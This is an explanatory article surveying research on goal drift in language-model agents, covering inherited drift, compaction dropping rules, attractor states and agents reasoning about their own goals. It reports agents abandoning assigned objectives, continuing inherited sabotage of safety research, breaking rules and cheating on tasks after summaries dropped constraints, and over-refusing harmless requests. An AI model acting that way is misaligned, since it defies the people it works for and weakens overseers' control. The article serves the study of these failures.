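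In a harder version, the final objective was low emissions, but the prompt instructed the agent to pursue profit first, until the fund had grown to a certain size. The agent then had to detect that the fund had reached that size and switch objectives. Longer periods of pursuing profit produced more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made a wrong investment in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. Drift through inaction was consistently higher than drift through action, so agents that had begun to buy the right shares often still held the wrong ones.

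Arike and colleagues tested three explanations for this drift:

- **Distance from the instructions.** They replaced the detour with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most drift scores fell well below their original level, so distance alone explains little.
- **Pattern matching.** They replaced everything the agent had written during the detour with random strings. The more of these strings the context contained, the higher the drift, especially in models that had drifted most in the original task.
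- **Reasoning about the goal.** They swapped transcripts between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a detour that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written, while Sonnet, continuing GPT-4o mini's, made wrong investments for the first time.

They favour pattern matching but call the evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The test is also a flawed measure of objectives, because an agent that copies random strings makes no trades, which counts as maximum drift even though the agent isn't pursuing the other objective either.

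Pattern matching is consistent with treating the model as a mixture of characters, since 64 quarters of profit-seeking would be 64 pieces of evidence for a profit-seeking character. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's steadiness also fits this account. The prompt told the agent to pursue profit during the detour, so even an agent committed to low emissions would have done so. Text that both characters are equally likely to write doesn't change their weights, so a model that takes the instruction into account has no reason to update. When an agent deviates without permission, the context contains no instruction that explains the deviation.

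### Taking over another agent's drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading task in March 2026 with newer models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both with and without reasoning. They ran each experiment with ten seeds and measured drift from the agent's current investments:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 · (R − W)/T,

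where R and W are the amounts in right and wrong shares and T is the total budget. An agent with 75% of its money in the right shares and 25% in the wrong ones scores 0.25. Because the score ignores past holdings, an agent that corrects itself can return to zero.

With profit as the objective, the newer models showed practically no drift through 30 quarters of direct pressure. The researchers then gave them the transcript of a run in which the older GPT-4o mini had drifted over 30 quarters, and let each model continue for ten more. The system prompt still assigned profit as the objective. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning Gemini continued the drift and generally increased it. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude typically identified the right objective but had trouble returning to it. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to it. This is inherited drift, in which an agent that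 would not have left its objective on its own continues a deviation already present in its context.

Results also varied considerably between runs of the same model, although every run inherited the same 30 quarters. The researchers conclude that resistance is brittle and sensitive to minor changes in context. Using a single transcript limits the result, since another drifting run might be easier or harder to abandon. Agents in this simulation also receive messages praising their new direction once they drift, so a successor may be following the apparent approval of the fund's stakeholders as well as its predecessor's example.

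Newer models inherited drift more strongly when the earlier model had been through a detour. In this setup, GPT-4o mini completed a phase of low-emission investing, then ten quarters in which it should have pursued profit, before a newer model took over. When the low-emission phase lasted 16 quarters, only GPT-5.1 and the reasoning Gemini consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. When it lasted 32, only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the other models recognized the new objective and spent new money on profitable shares, but they did not sell the green shares they had inherited. The deviation was now part of the portfolio, so it would remain even if the scaffold deleted the whole transcript.

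Some apparent drift may just come from vague instructions. GPT-5-mini returned fully to its objective only when the prompt stated that the budget included shares it already held.

Another test gave agents their own history instead of a weaker model's. After each agent had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to assign low emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning Claude consistently stayed with profit, while the other models switched. Almost every run followed one objective completely. The mixture also ends at one extreme or the other, but a model that overlooked the new prompt would produce the same pattern. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models that stayed with profit had missed the change or disregarded it.

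A much simpler test might predict resistance. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user. Menon and colleagues gave each model a profit goal in the system prompt, immediately followed it with a user message demanding low emissions, and recorded which instruction the model followed over ten runs.

| Model | Continued GPT-4o mini's drift under pressure? | Switched when the system prompt changed? | Followed the system prompt over the user? |
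|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | No | Yes | In every run |
| GPT-5-mini | No | Yes | In every run |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | No | More than any other model outside the GPT-5 family |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Partly | Yes | More than without reasoning |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | Yes | Yes | Rarely |

Qwen3-235B came third on the hierarchy test but was among the models most prone to drift. Gemini usually favored the user's instructions but immediately adopted a changed system prompt. Whether a model obeys the right instruction at the start of a run is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will still obey that instruction after a long history that conflicts with it.

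In a second environment, agents sorted emergency-room patients and had to put insured patients first, while the hospital's messages and patients' deaths pressed them to go by medical need. With five seeds per experiment, most models recovered fully from the history they inherited, and only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift in the pressure test. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, and they also mention the models' own values as a possible cause. The second explanation would be surprising, since most people would find the assigned rule more objectionable than sorting by medical need. A drift score from one environment is a poor guide to drift in another.

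Models also inherit more serious deviations. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether four Claude models would sabotage AI safety research. None did so unprompted. The institute then placed each model in a run whose earlier reasoning and actions had begun such sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and a preview of Opus 4.7 in none. The Opus 4.7 preview showed signs of recognizing that it was being evaluated, which may partly explain its result.

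### Beliefs that shift as the context grows

A deviation can also start when an agent changes its view of what is true or right. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, let them discuss or read about the subject, and asked again. They counted a shift if the second answer took a different side from the first. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions. When the other model tried to persuade it with relevant facts, the share was 72.7%.

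These figures don't mean that GPT-5 would abandon half of its views in any long conversation. For the safety questions, the researchers chose requests that one model accepted and its opponent refused, so there was a plausible case for each side. Some changes may also have been reasonable, since a model should sometimes change its view in response to a good argument. The effects were smaller without an opponent. Reading long texts about politics shifted 13.5% of GPT-5's answers and 27.2% of answers from xAI's Grok 4. Fewer answers changed when models did their own web research, perhaps because the research agent read only short excerpts.

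Changes in an agent's beliefs matter mainly if its actions change too. Geng and colleagues built tasks in which the choice of tool implies a position, as booking a vegan restaurant might imply a view of veganism. After the debates, 40.6% of GPT-5's actions had shifted. For Claude Sonnet 4, 40.0% of actions had shifted, but only 24.9% of stated beliefs. Measuring only stated beliefs may therefore miss much of the change in an agent's behavior.

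Over ten rounds of persuasion, stated beliefs changed early and then levelled off, as drift does in some other long conversations, while actions kept changing. A short test that ends when the model's answers have settled would miss the later changes in its actions.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether specific sentences in a text cause the shifts. Masking up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to the question did not consistently reduce the shifts, and giving the model only those sentences did not reliably reproduce the full effect. The influence seems to come from the text's general framing, which is consistent with the gradual drift, without distinct forks, found in resampled reasoning. The team measured the shifts immediately after each task and did not test how long they last.

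### What memory carries into the next session

When a session ends or the context fills up, most of the transcript disappears. A deviation can survive this if the agent has saved it in memory. Some agents store records of completed tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples for new work. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that an error in a stored record spreads to similar tasks whenever the agent retrieves that record. If the agent also stores the new result, it then has two bad examples to learn from.

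An accurate memory can also distort later work. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a note that a user likes economy travel can lead an agent to choose an "economy" setting in an unrelated tool. An automatic scan of 6,062 publicly listed tools flagged 608 with settings vulnerable to this effect. In a follow-up test, memories skewed the agent's choices in 42 of 50 flagged tools, but in only 3 of 50 unflagged tools. The same memory can tilt hundreds of choices in the same direction, even though no single choice amounts to a new objective.

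### What a summary leaves out

In a long session, the scaffold usually makes room by compaction, which replaces older text with a summary. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents still follow rules after compaction. Each scenario gave an agent a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a stretch of routine work and then a request that would break the rule. Seven models ran each of nine scenarios three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. No model broke a rule when the full history was in view, but the violation rate was 30% after one compaction. Each of these two conditions had 189 episodes, and the remaining episodes tested attacks, defences and agents with no rule.

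Violations depended on whether the summary kept the rule. In a subset of the episodes, which also included attacks on the summarizer, agents violated the rule in 0% of cases where it survived and 38% where it didn't. Chen then used the model GLM-5.1 to separate the effect of losing the rule from the effect of context length. The model never broke the rule in a long, uncompressed context. It broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when the rule was restored to the same summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports the same contrast across five models, with violation rates of 0% when the summary kept the constraints and 87% when it omitted them.

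The model that writes the summary can affect the violation rate more than the model that acts on it. In a comparison of three models, every agent had a violation rate between 7% and 13% when working from summaries by GLM-5.1. When GLM-5.1 worked from a summary by DeepSeek-V4, its rate was 53%. The deviation carries over because the summary leaves something out, and the second agent has no way to notice the omission.

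Compaction mainly weakens rules that exist only in the context. Violations of house rules, such as a spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as leaking someone's social security number. Rules in the system message, which many scaffolds preserve, were not lost. Over four successive compactions, violations rose from zero to 78%.

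Chen's scenarios used deliberately short summaries and ended with a request to do the forbidden thing, so the rates should be lower in everyday use. By contrast, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested agents on tasks that take hours, such as reproducing a research paper. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly depended on how early, and therefore how often, the scaffold compacted the context. The agents could reread their work in files, and the goal stayed the same throughout.

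The agents' summaries preserved their rules less well. In one task, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, even though the summarizing prompt explicitly asked for constraints. Each summary drew on the one before it, so a rule that was omitted once could not return. Omissions per summary varied by model, from 0.51 rules for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

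But the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't have been the original cause. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may partly explain why the rules went missing, since an agent in the middle of a forbidden action has little reason to restate the rule against it. If so, the deviation would remove from the context the text that might have corrected it.

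Summaries tend to preserve an agent's task better than the limits on it. In 44 real coding sessions in which users steered the agent as it worked, summaries kept 81% of the users' 269 instructions. They lost only 6% of the instructions on what to build, but about 36% of those on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone.

Chen proposes copying each rule word for word into the context after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero in the main experiment, but it works only for rules that someone can identify and quote. In the library example, it would preserve a ban on changing the customer database, but the unrequested migration would still be in the summary as work in progress, with no explicit rule against finishing it.

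## Do different paths lead back to the same place?

The main argument for convergence is that an accident early in a run happens once, while the model's weights and standing instructions affect every later step. The coding agent's note about the library, for example, would have to keep influencing the agent through hundreds of rereadings of the assigned task. If such notes rarely had a lasting effect, a developer could predict where runs end without knowing how they got there.

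An attractor is a pattern of behaviour that agents' runs tend to settle into from different starting points. The term comes from the study of dynamical systems. The starting points that lead to an attractor form its basin.

### Drift that levels off

Suppose each step keeps 80% of the agent's existing deviation. On the drift scale of the trading experiments, a deviation of 0.2 shrinks to 0.16 after one step and to 0.2 · 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.02, after ten.

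If pressure from outside also adds 0.02 at every step, the rule becomes

D(t + 1) = 0.8 · D(t) + 0.02.

This leaves a drift of 0.1 unchanged, because 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.1. Agents that start with a drift of 0 or 0.2 both converge to 0.1. The early history stops mattering, but the agent never fully returns to its objective.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, proposed a general version of this rule for conversations:

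D(t + 1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t).

D(t) is the model's distance from goal-consistent behaviour at turn t, g is the systematic change, η is a random shock of limited size, and δ is the effect of a correction, such as a reminder of the goal. In the example above, g(D) = 0.02 − 0.2 · D. As long as g closes a fixed share of the gap to the settling level each turn, the effect of early events fades to nothing. If 80% of the gap remains after each turn and shocks are at most 0.01, the agent ends up within 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05 of its settling level.

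This pull is an assumption of the model, so experiments have to show that it exists. Dongre and colleagues measured D as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a test model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, their reference for goal-consistent behaviour. In one task, a model had to rewrite a passage for eight turns as exactly three bullet points, in a formal tone and within a word limit, while the user asked for an increasingly conversational style. D fluctuated but did not keep growing. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 170 and then 160 words when the limit was 130, and returned to 125 after a reminder.

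The team then fitted a straight line, a + b · D, to the change in distance from each turn to the next, where D is the current distance. If b is negative, large distances tend to shrink, and the distance settles at −a/b.

| Model | Slope, no reminders | Settling level, no reminders | Slope, with reminders | Settling level, with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | −1.25 | 0.6 |
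| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | −2.44 | 17.6 |

Every slope is negative, which the paper describes as a restoring force. But unrelated turns would also give a negative slope, of −1. Suppose each turn's distance is a fresh draw with an average of 15. The expected change is −5 after a turn at 20 and +3 after a turn at 12, so the line through these changes has a slope of −1. An agent that kept 80% of its deviation from one turn to the next would show a slope of −0.2. Taken literally, the slope of −2.44 describes swings that grow by 44% each turn instead of settling. Eight turns give only seven changes, too few to estimate a slope reliably. The distance did not build up in this task, but that is weak evidence for a force that would bring back an agent after hours of straying.

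Reminders had a clearer effect in a second experiment, where models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average distance by 6% to 12%. Another model scored the replies for staying in character and on goal, and the score rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. In some cases the distance later began to rise again, which the linear example also predicts. If one reminder lowers drift by 0.1, almost 90% of that effect is gone ten steps later, because the effects of corrections fade as fast as those of accidental disturbances. The scaffold has to keep repeating the reminder for the effect to last.

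### Models that talk to each other

Conversations between models show settling more clearly because no person steers them. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, some between two copies of one model and others between different models. An embedding program turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers, so that replies with similar content have similar numbers. Ko and Geiping then subtracted each topic's average from these numbers, leaving mostly what was characteristic of the model.

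When a model debated itself, its replies started near those of the other models, then moved towards a region of its own over the course of the debate. This also happened when both sides were neutral discussants. Selected debates repeated with three random seeds ended in comparable regions.

Ko and Geiping measured how distinct these regions are with a basin separation score. For each model, they took the average squared distance between its final replies and those of its nearest neighbour, then divided this by the spread of the model's own final replies (their average squared distance from their centre). They count any score above 1 as separation, and the scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

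That threshold is too easy to pass. The average squared distance between two clusters A and B always equals the squared gap between their centres plus both spreads, so

score = 1 + (gap² + spread of B)/(spread of A).

The score therefore cannot fall below 1, and two models with identically distributed endings would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2: Claude Opus, GPT-4.1 nano, Grok 4.1 and Nemotron. They may still have distinct regions, because clusters in 384 dimensions can be easy to tell apart even when their centres are close. But the plotted trajectories and the repeats are better evidence for the basins than the score.

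When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each model debated itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved further towards its partners than Claude Haiku did, averaging 0.67 compared with 0.27 on a scale where 0 means that a model ends where it would have ended against itself, and 1 means that it ends where its partner usually does. A model whose endings vary widely will tend to score high even if its partner has no influence, because a second debate would have ended somewhere else anyway. But the content of the debates also suggests that the influence was unequal. Claude Haiku comments on the conversation itself far more than the other models do, and its partners did so more with Haiku than with their own copies.

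Even if we knew the region where a debate would end, we could not predict from that which side a participant would be on. Grok models arguing for and against a claim came to sound alike but kept separate stances, whereas GPT models assigned to oppose a claim became more supportive of it.

### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

Anthropic reported the best-known attractor in language models in its May 2025 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4. When the company let two copies of the model talk without a task, the conversations moved to consciousness, then to mutual gratitude, and eventually to spiritual phrases, emojis and near-silence. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic, which had not intentionally trained the model to do this, called the pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor.

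In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Kyle Fish, the Anthropic researcher who ran the experiments, recalls that the conversations differed in flavour and exact end point but nearly all followed the same sequence. Rodriguez, who also interviewed Fish, reports that the sequence appeared even after adversarial openings.

One explanation is that many runs end in the same place because they all compound the same small bias. Scott Alexander's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten) compares this to repeatedly passing a picture through an image generator, which can turn a slight tendency into a caricature. If each reply were 10% warmer than the message it answered, the text would be about 17 times as warm after 30 turns (1.1³⁰). The retention factor would then be above 1 instead of 0.8, and warmth would stop growing only when the text could hardly become more ecstatic.

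An agent that has a task deviates from it by entering such an attractor. In automated safety tests where Claude Opus 4 had a specific task or role, including harmful ones, about 13% of interactions reached the bliss state within 50 turns. In one interaction, an auditor was trying to elicit dangerous reward-seeking. The model began by planning darknet nodes and cryptocurrency laundering, and ended with Zen phrases about a gateless gate. The drift was fortunate in this case because the plan was harmful, but the same drift would make an agent halfway through a database repair abandon useful work.

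How far the pattern goes also depends on whether the models can end the conversation. According to the part of the system card that Nautilus reprinted, some conversations ended naturally after about seven turns, typically reaching philosophy and gratitude but not the final stage. The models reached that stage when they had to keep talking.

Later Claude models settled on other topics, so an attractor measured in one model is a poor guide to its successor's. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. The most common topic was consciousness for Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations), performativity for Opus 4.6 (46%), the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (50%) and uncertainty for Mythos Preview. *Section 7* of the same notes adds that 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations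 ended in coherent loops of commentary about themselves.

The pattern isn't unique to Claude. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had two copies of each of seven newer models exchange 60 messages, and asked another model to identify the phase each conversation had reached. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B entered the spiritual phases within the first half and stayed there. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4.3 mostly didn't. One Grok conversation settled into following an imaginary lawsuit about a flood, from hearing to appeal to sanctions, and a GPT-4.1 nano conversation went from a myth about a divine weaver to laying out a PDF. Each conversation by these two models went somewhere different, so only some models tend to converge.

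### What a conversation leaves behind

Lopez-Sola and colleagues then put finished conversations into the models' context and gave them questionnaires. On average, the six models that completed the questionnaires now described the world as better, safer, more enticing and more alive. They also moved towards moral relativism and the view that nature is conscious, and away from mechanical explanations. The prompt inviting them to explore freely caused part of the shift, but the full dialogue changed more answers, and changed them by more, than that prompt alone.

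The dialogues also increased the share of safe replies to requests for hazardous scientific information in all five models that had room to improve. The gain was large for Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, modest for Grok and marginal for GPT-4.1 nano. The dialogues also made Grok refuse about six times as many harmless requests.

Gains were larger after conversations that ended in bliss, but those conversations came mostly from Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, while the others came mostly from GPT-4.1 nano and Grok, so the difference may be due to the models. With DeepSeek, harmful requests also succeeded less often after dialogues that opened with an arithmetic problem, so a long, calm exchange on any topic may be enough to produce the effect.

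Claude Haiku 4.5 showed path dependence more sharply. It answered all 42 questions about its worldview when it had no previous dialogue in its context, but declined all 42 when the context contained its own 60-message dialogue. In one case, it explained that the conversation had established that it had no privileged access to truth about its own nature. The dialogue changed which requests the model would carry out, even though it had no spiritual phase.

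### Projects that agents choose for themselves

Conversations are only indirect evidence of how agents act. The most direct evidence on self-chosen objectives comes from *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025). Szeider gave agents a memory and a way to message an operator, and told them that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each run had ten cycles, and the agent's closing note from one cycle became the input to the next. Szeider ran each of six models three times.

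Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs the agent produced things such as designs or algorithms, in four it ran experiments on its own thinking, and in seven it built philosophical theories of its own nature. All six runs by GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 fell into the first group, and all three by Claude Opus 4.1 fell into the last. Runs by Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were split between experiments and philosophy, and Grok 4 showed each pattern once.

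If each run's pattern were random, a given model would show the same pattern in all three runs with probability 1/9, and three or more of six models would do so with probability of about 2%. The choice of model therefore probably affects the pattern. However, Szeider defined the patterns after seeing the runs and set the temperature at 0.2 or lower, which reduces variety between runs.

Agents that followed the same pattern still worked on different projects. One o3 agent started with ant colonies, had the idea of "negative pheromones" that mark bad routes, and spent the remaining cycles turning it into an algorithm and checking its code for bugs. One GPT-5 agent refined designs, while another built a system for managing personal knowledge. Someone who knew the model could have predicted that it would build something, but not what. That matters little when the project is a harmless hobby,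 but such a coarse prediction isn't of much use when the agent has access to a company's systems.

A larger study, *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), suggests that the projects also depend on the prompt. Szeider's prompt told agents that they "must proactively choose what to explore". *Read and Ignore* placed ten mostly small or older models in folders of public-service records with prompts such as "Do what you want." In 80% of these 1,800 open-ended runs, the agent wrote no file and continued until it reached the turn or time limit, often rereading what it had already read. In 19%, it produced a document or a self-chosen task. That share ranged from none for Gemma-3-12B to 90% for Apertus-8B, much of whose output was boilerplate. Models ranked similarly in a nearly empty folder (a correlation of 0.79), so the tendency to produce something carried over between settings. In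 about a third of the runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction, but the set-up gave it no way to ask for one.

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) found that agents choosing their own tasks sometimes repeated a task in the next run because they had not recorded doing it. This repetition could be mistaken for convergence on a favourite objective.

Over longer periods, different histories can lead copies of the same model to do different kinds of work. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks with lasting memories, internet access and files in which each agent described itself. Two of them, sami and uro, used the same Claude model. Sami mainly wrote essays and sold one collection as a book, while uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Chance encounters also influenced what the agents made. Sami, for example, built a small game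 largely because a stranger had asked for one on a forum.

The team embedded the agents' messages and measured how easily one agent's output could be told from another's. For self-directed work, this separation rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then levelled off well above its starting point. It stayed near zero in the shared chat. If the researchers had looked only at the chat, they would have concluded that the agents were converging.

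This was an open-ended demonstration without controls. The researchers changed the software as they went. Early on, they removed an instruction against independent goals and told the agents they were "artificial life". Those changes may explain why the agents took up projects at all, but they don't obviously explain why one copy of Claude became a writer and another a composer.

### When deviations fade and when they lock in

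A system with more than one attractor can show both convergence and path dependence. Suppose an agent's deviation is measured on a scale from 0, the assigned repair, to 1, the unrequested migration. Each step removes 20% of the remaining distance to 0 if the agent is below 0.5, or to 1 if it is above 0.5. After ten steps, an agent that starts at 0.45 is at about 0.05, and one that starts at 0.55 is at about 0.95. Agents that start on the same side of 0.5 therefore end up close together, while agents that start on opposite sides end up far apart, even if they started close together. The mixture of two characters described earlier also ends near one extreme or the other.

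In this example, a reminder that moves the second agent by 0.1 brings it back if it comes at the start. Ten steps later, the same reminder moves the agent only from 0.95 to 0.85, and the agent then returns to the migration. A reminder that works well in an eight-turn test may therefore fail to bring back an agent that has spent a day on the wrong project. Several otherwise steady models did not recover from inherited drift, which is consistent with this example.

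Deviations should fade when the original instructions stay in the context, when the agent can check its conclusions against something outside its own text, and when none of its actions are hard to reverse. They tend to persist when each reply amplifies the deviation in the last one, or when the agent stores its new direction in memory and keeps rereading it. Other agents can correct a deviation or reinforce it. A reviewer that keeps returning to the assigned task acts as a repeated reminder, while a copy of the same model may share the bias and strengthen it slightly.

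The unequal pull in the debates suggests that replacing that reviewer with a different model could move a run towards another basin. However, Ko and Geiping paired their models from the first turn, so their results don't show how easily a new partner could move a run that has already settled.

An agent's earlier actions can affect what it does even after it returns to its original objective. Suppose the coding agent has replaced the library in half of the program's files when a reminder brings it fully back to its assigned objective of making the tests pass. The program now mixes two incompatible libraries and fails more tests than before. Undoing the changes might take longer than finishing them, so the agent may complete the migration anyway, but now as a way to make the tests pass.

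## What happens when an agent reasons about its own goals?

An agent can drift a long way without asking what its goal is. The coding agent, for example, could finish replacing the library without considering whether anyone wanted it replaced. If it did consider this, the result would probably be good, because it would reread its instructions, see that the migration was its own idea and drop it. But it might also notice that it is supposed to make the tests pass because the developer asked it to, and go on to ask why it does what developers ask.

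An agent's goals are reflectively stable if they persist after the agent reasons about them. If they aren't stable, the agent could end a run far from its assigned objective without any outside influence. Herd argued in September 2025 that agents built on language models will probably reason about their goals eventually, and that we have no good way to predict what they will conclude.

### From the task to the reasons for it

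Herd imagines a near-future model, nicknamed SuperClaude, that works through long jobs roughly as a smart, focused person would and remembers some of what it learns. He assumes its training went well, so it behaves kindly and honestly and has no secret aim in its weights. Anything that goes wrong must therefore come from its thinking.

Clarifying its goals helps an agent do long tasks well. If a user asks for a faster website, the agent will do better work if it first finds out whether the user is worried about loading times on phones or the server bill. Herd sees no sharp line that would limit this skill to the user's request. An agent that can ask what a subtask is for can also ask what the task is for, and then why it accepts tasks at all.

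An agent has a reason to find out what its goal is, even if it has no reason to want a different one. A model's highest goals are implicit in its weights, which represent them imprecisely, and an agent that misunderstands its own goal is likely to fail at it. Herd agrees that questioning a goal makes little sense if the only result is to change it. If an agent's goal is to fetch coffee, deciding to want something else won't get the coffee fetched.

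An agent trying to work out what its goals are may consider hypothetical cases. A person deciding whether to give a stranger five dollars might ask what they would do the next time, and the hundred times after that. An agent might similarly ask how one of its values would apply if it ran the world. Its training probably included few such cases, so its answer depends on how the training happens to generalize. The agent's own reasoning has then caused a distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations in which a model was trained or tested and those it meets in use. Such shifts usually come from the outside world.

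The agent's memory can then make its conclusion permanent, which Herd compares to a liquid turning solid. An agent with two open-ended goals can't put maximum effort into both, so it has a reason to rank them. Once it notices that its goals might change, it also has a reason to protect the ranking from later changes, for instance by writing it down. Herd once hoped that agents would do this early and so preserve the goals their developers intended. He now finds this unlikely by default, because an agent about to fix its priorities has a strong reason to check first that they are right, and it may change them as a result.

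Memory also makes rare conclusions matter. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a new view of its goals in each task. If it forgets everything between tasks, the new view affects about one task in 10,000. If all its tasks share a memory and it never gives up the new view, the chance that it holds that view after 10,000 tasks is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

### Why the conclusion is hard to predict

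Developers train a model to complete tasks, to reason broadly and to behave well. These pressures may favour different conclusions about what the model's goal is, and they interact over chains of thought that can go far beyond the training data.

Training on long tasks discourages a model from switching goals, because a model that abandons the task fails it. But Herd points out that this pressure fades as goal-switching disappears, because there is less of it to penalize. The model ends up with about as much resistance to changing its goals as the training situations required. A situation that gives it a stronger reason to reconsider than training did may overcome that resistance.

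Several goals can also produce the same good behaviour. A model that reliably follows instructions might be aiming to do what its user says, to do what its user would approve of on reflection, or to produce text that looks like compliance. Herd counts only the plausible goals, because he regards the number of conceivable ones as irrelevant, and asks whether the intended goal is more likely than all the others combined. If it were three times as likely as each of five rivals, its chance would still be only 3/8.

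Herd allows that SuperClaude might still settle on kind goals, or decide it has no overriding goal and carry on as before. A kind ten-year-old rarely grows up to be a sadist, however much they think about ethics in between. Herd credits this to brain mechanisms for empathy and social reward, which keep working whatever the child concludes. He doesn't think language models have an equivalent, so he expects their reasoning to be less constrained.

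### Can an agent reason its way out of its training?

The main objection in the discussion of Herd's article is that following instructions may be a model's equivalent of a drive like thirst. People can think about why they get thirsty, but they can't decide to stop being thirsty. A model can likewise reason about the fact that it produces tokens, but it can't stop producing them. Following instructions is not quite as fixed as producing tokens, but developers have used an enormous amount of computation to train models to do it, and an agent could reason about this tendency at length without losing it.

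Herd replies that people and agents act partly on goals they have stated to themselves, and that these can override built-in goals, as they did for the hunger strikers the objector mentioned. As a concession, he changed much of the article to describe agents as reinterpreting their goals rather than "changing" them, though he still thinks an agent could be quite wrong about its highest goal and then change its mind entirely.

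The weaker claim is harder to answer. An agent can keep a deeply trained habit of following instructions and still change what it counts as an instruction. The coding agent's note to "replace the library everywhere" is worded like an instruction, and the agent reads it before every later step, so it could obey the note without the habit weakening. But the developer's instructions are usually in the context too, and some models returned to them even after inheriting a long history of drift. Deep training is therefore a good reason to expect an agent to keep following instructions, but a weaker reason to expect it to follow the developer's.

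We have little direct evidence about what current models do. Herd held one long conversation with Claude Opus 4.1 and asked it the questions he thought a more persistent reasoner would ask itself. The model produced many of his arguments, but only after a lot of prodding. More or less unprompted, it also suggested preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals. A model can evidently reason this way, but we can't infer from one conversation full of leading questions how often an agent would start doing so on its own.

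### Three aims and three endings

The order of an agent's thoughts could determine which goal it pursues. Suppose the coding agent wants to finish quickly, leave the code tidy, and change as little as possible. When it compares these aims two at a time, it prefers speed to tidiness, tidiness to small changes, and small changes to speed. It starts with two of the aims, drops the loser, and compares the winner with the third.

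| First comparison | Winner | Second comparison | Aim left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X | X and Z | Z |
| Y and Z | Y | Y and X | X |
| Z and X | Z | Z and Y | Y |

An agent always ends up with the aim it left out of its first comparison. All three agents have the same preferences and use the same procedure, so to predict an agent's final aim, someone who knew both perfectly would still need to know which two aims it compared first. That might depend on an error message.

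If a fourth aim, W, beats each of the other three, it wins every comparison it enters, so W is the aim left at the end, whatever the order of comparisons. Adding instead an aim that loses to the other three, such as deleting the whole program, doesn't change the outcome, because that aim is eliminated in every order. A cycle makes the result unpredictable only among the aims at the top.

The share of triplets that are cycles in an agent's preferences is therefore an imperfect guide to how much order matters. With W at the top, one of the four possible triplets (X, Y and Z) is a cycle, but the order makes no difference. If an agent has a hundred aims and the only cycle is among the top three, just one triplet in 161,700 is a cycle, and yet the order determines the outcome.

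### How often models' preferences form cycles

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured cycles in the stated preferences of 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each question asked which of two outcomes the model would prefer, and the team repeated questions with the options in reverse order.

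They then sampled triplets and checked how often the preferences formed a cycle. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triplets, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. The rate fell steeply as models became more capable, and was below 1% for the largest. The team concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

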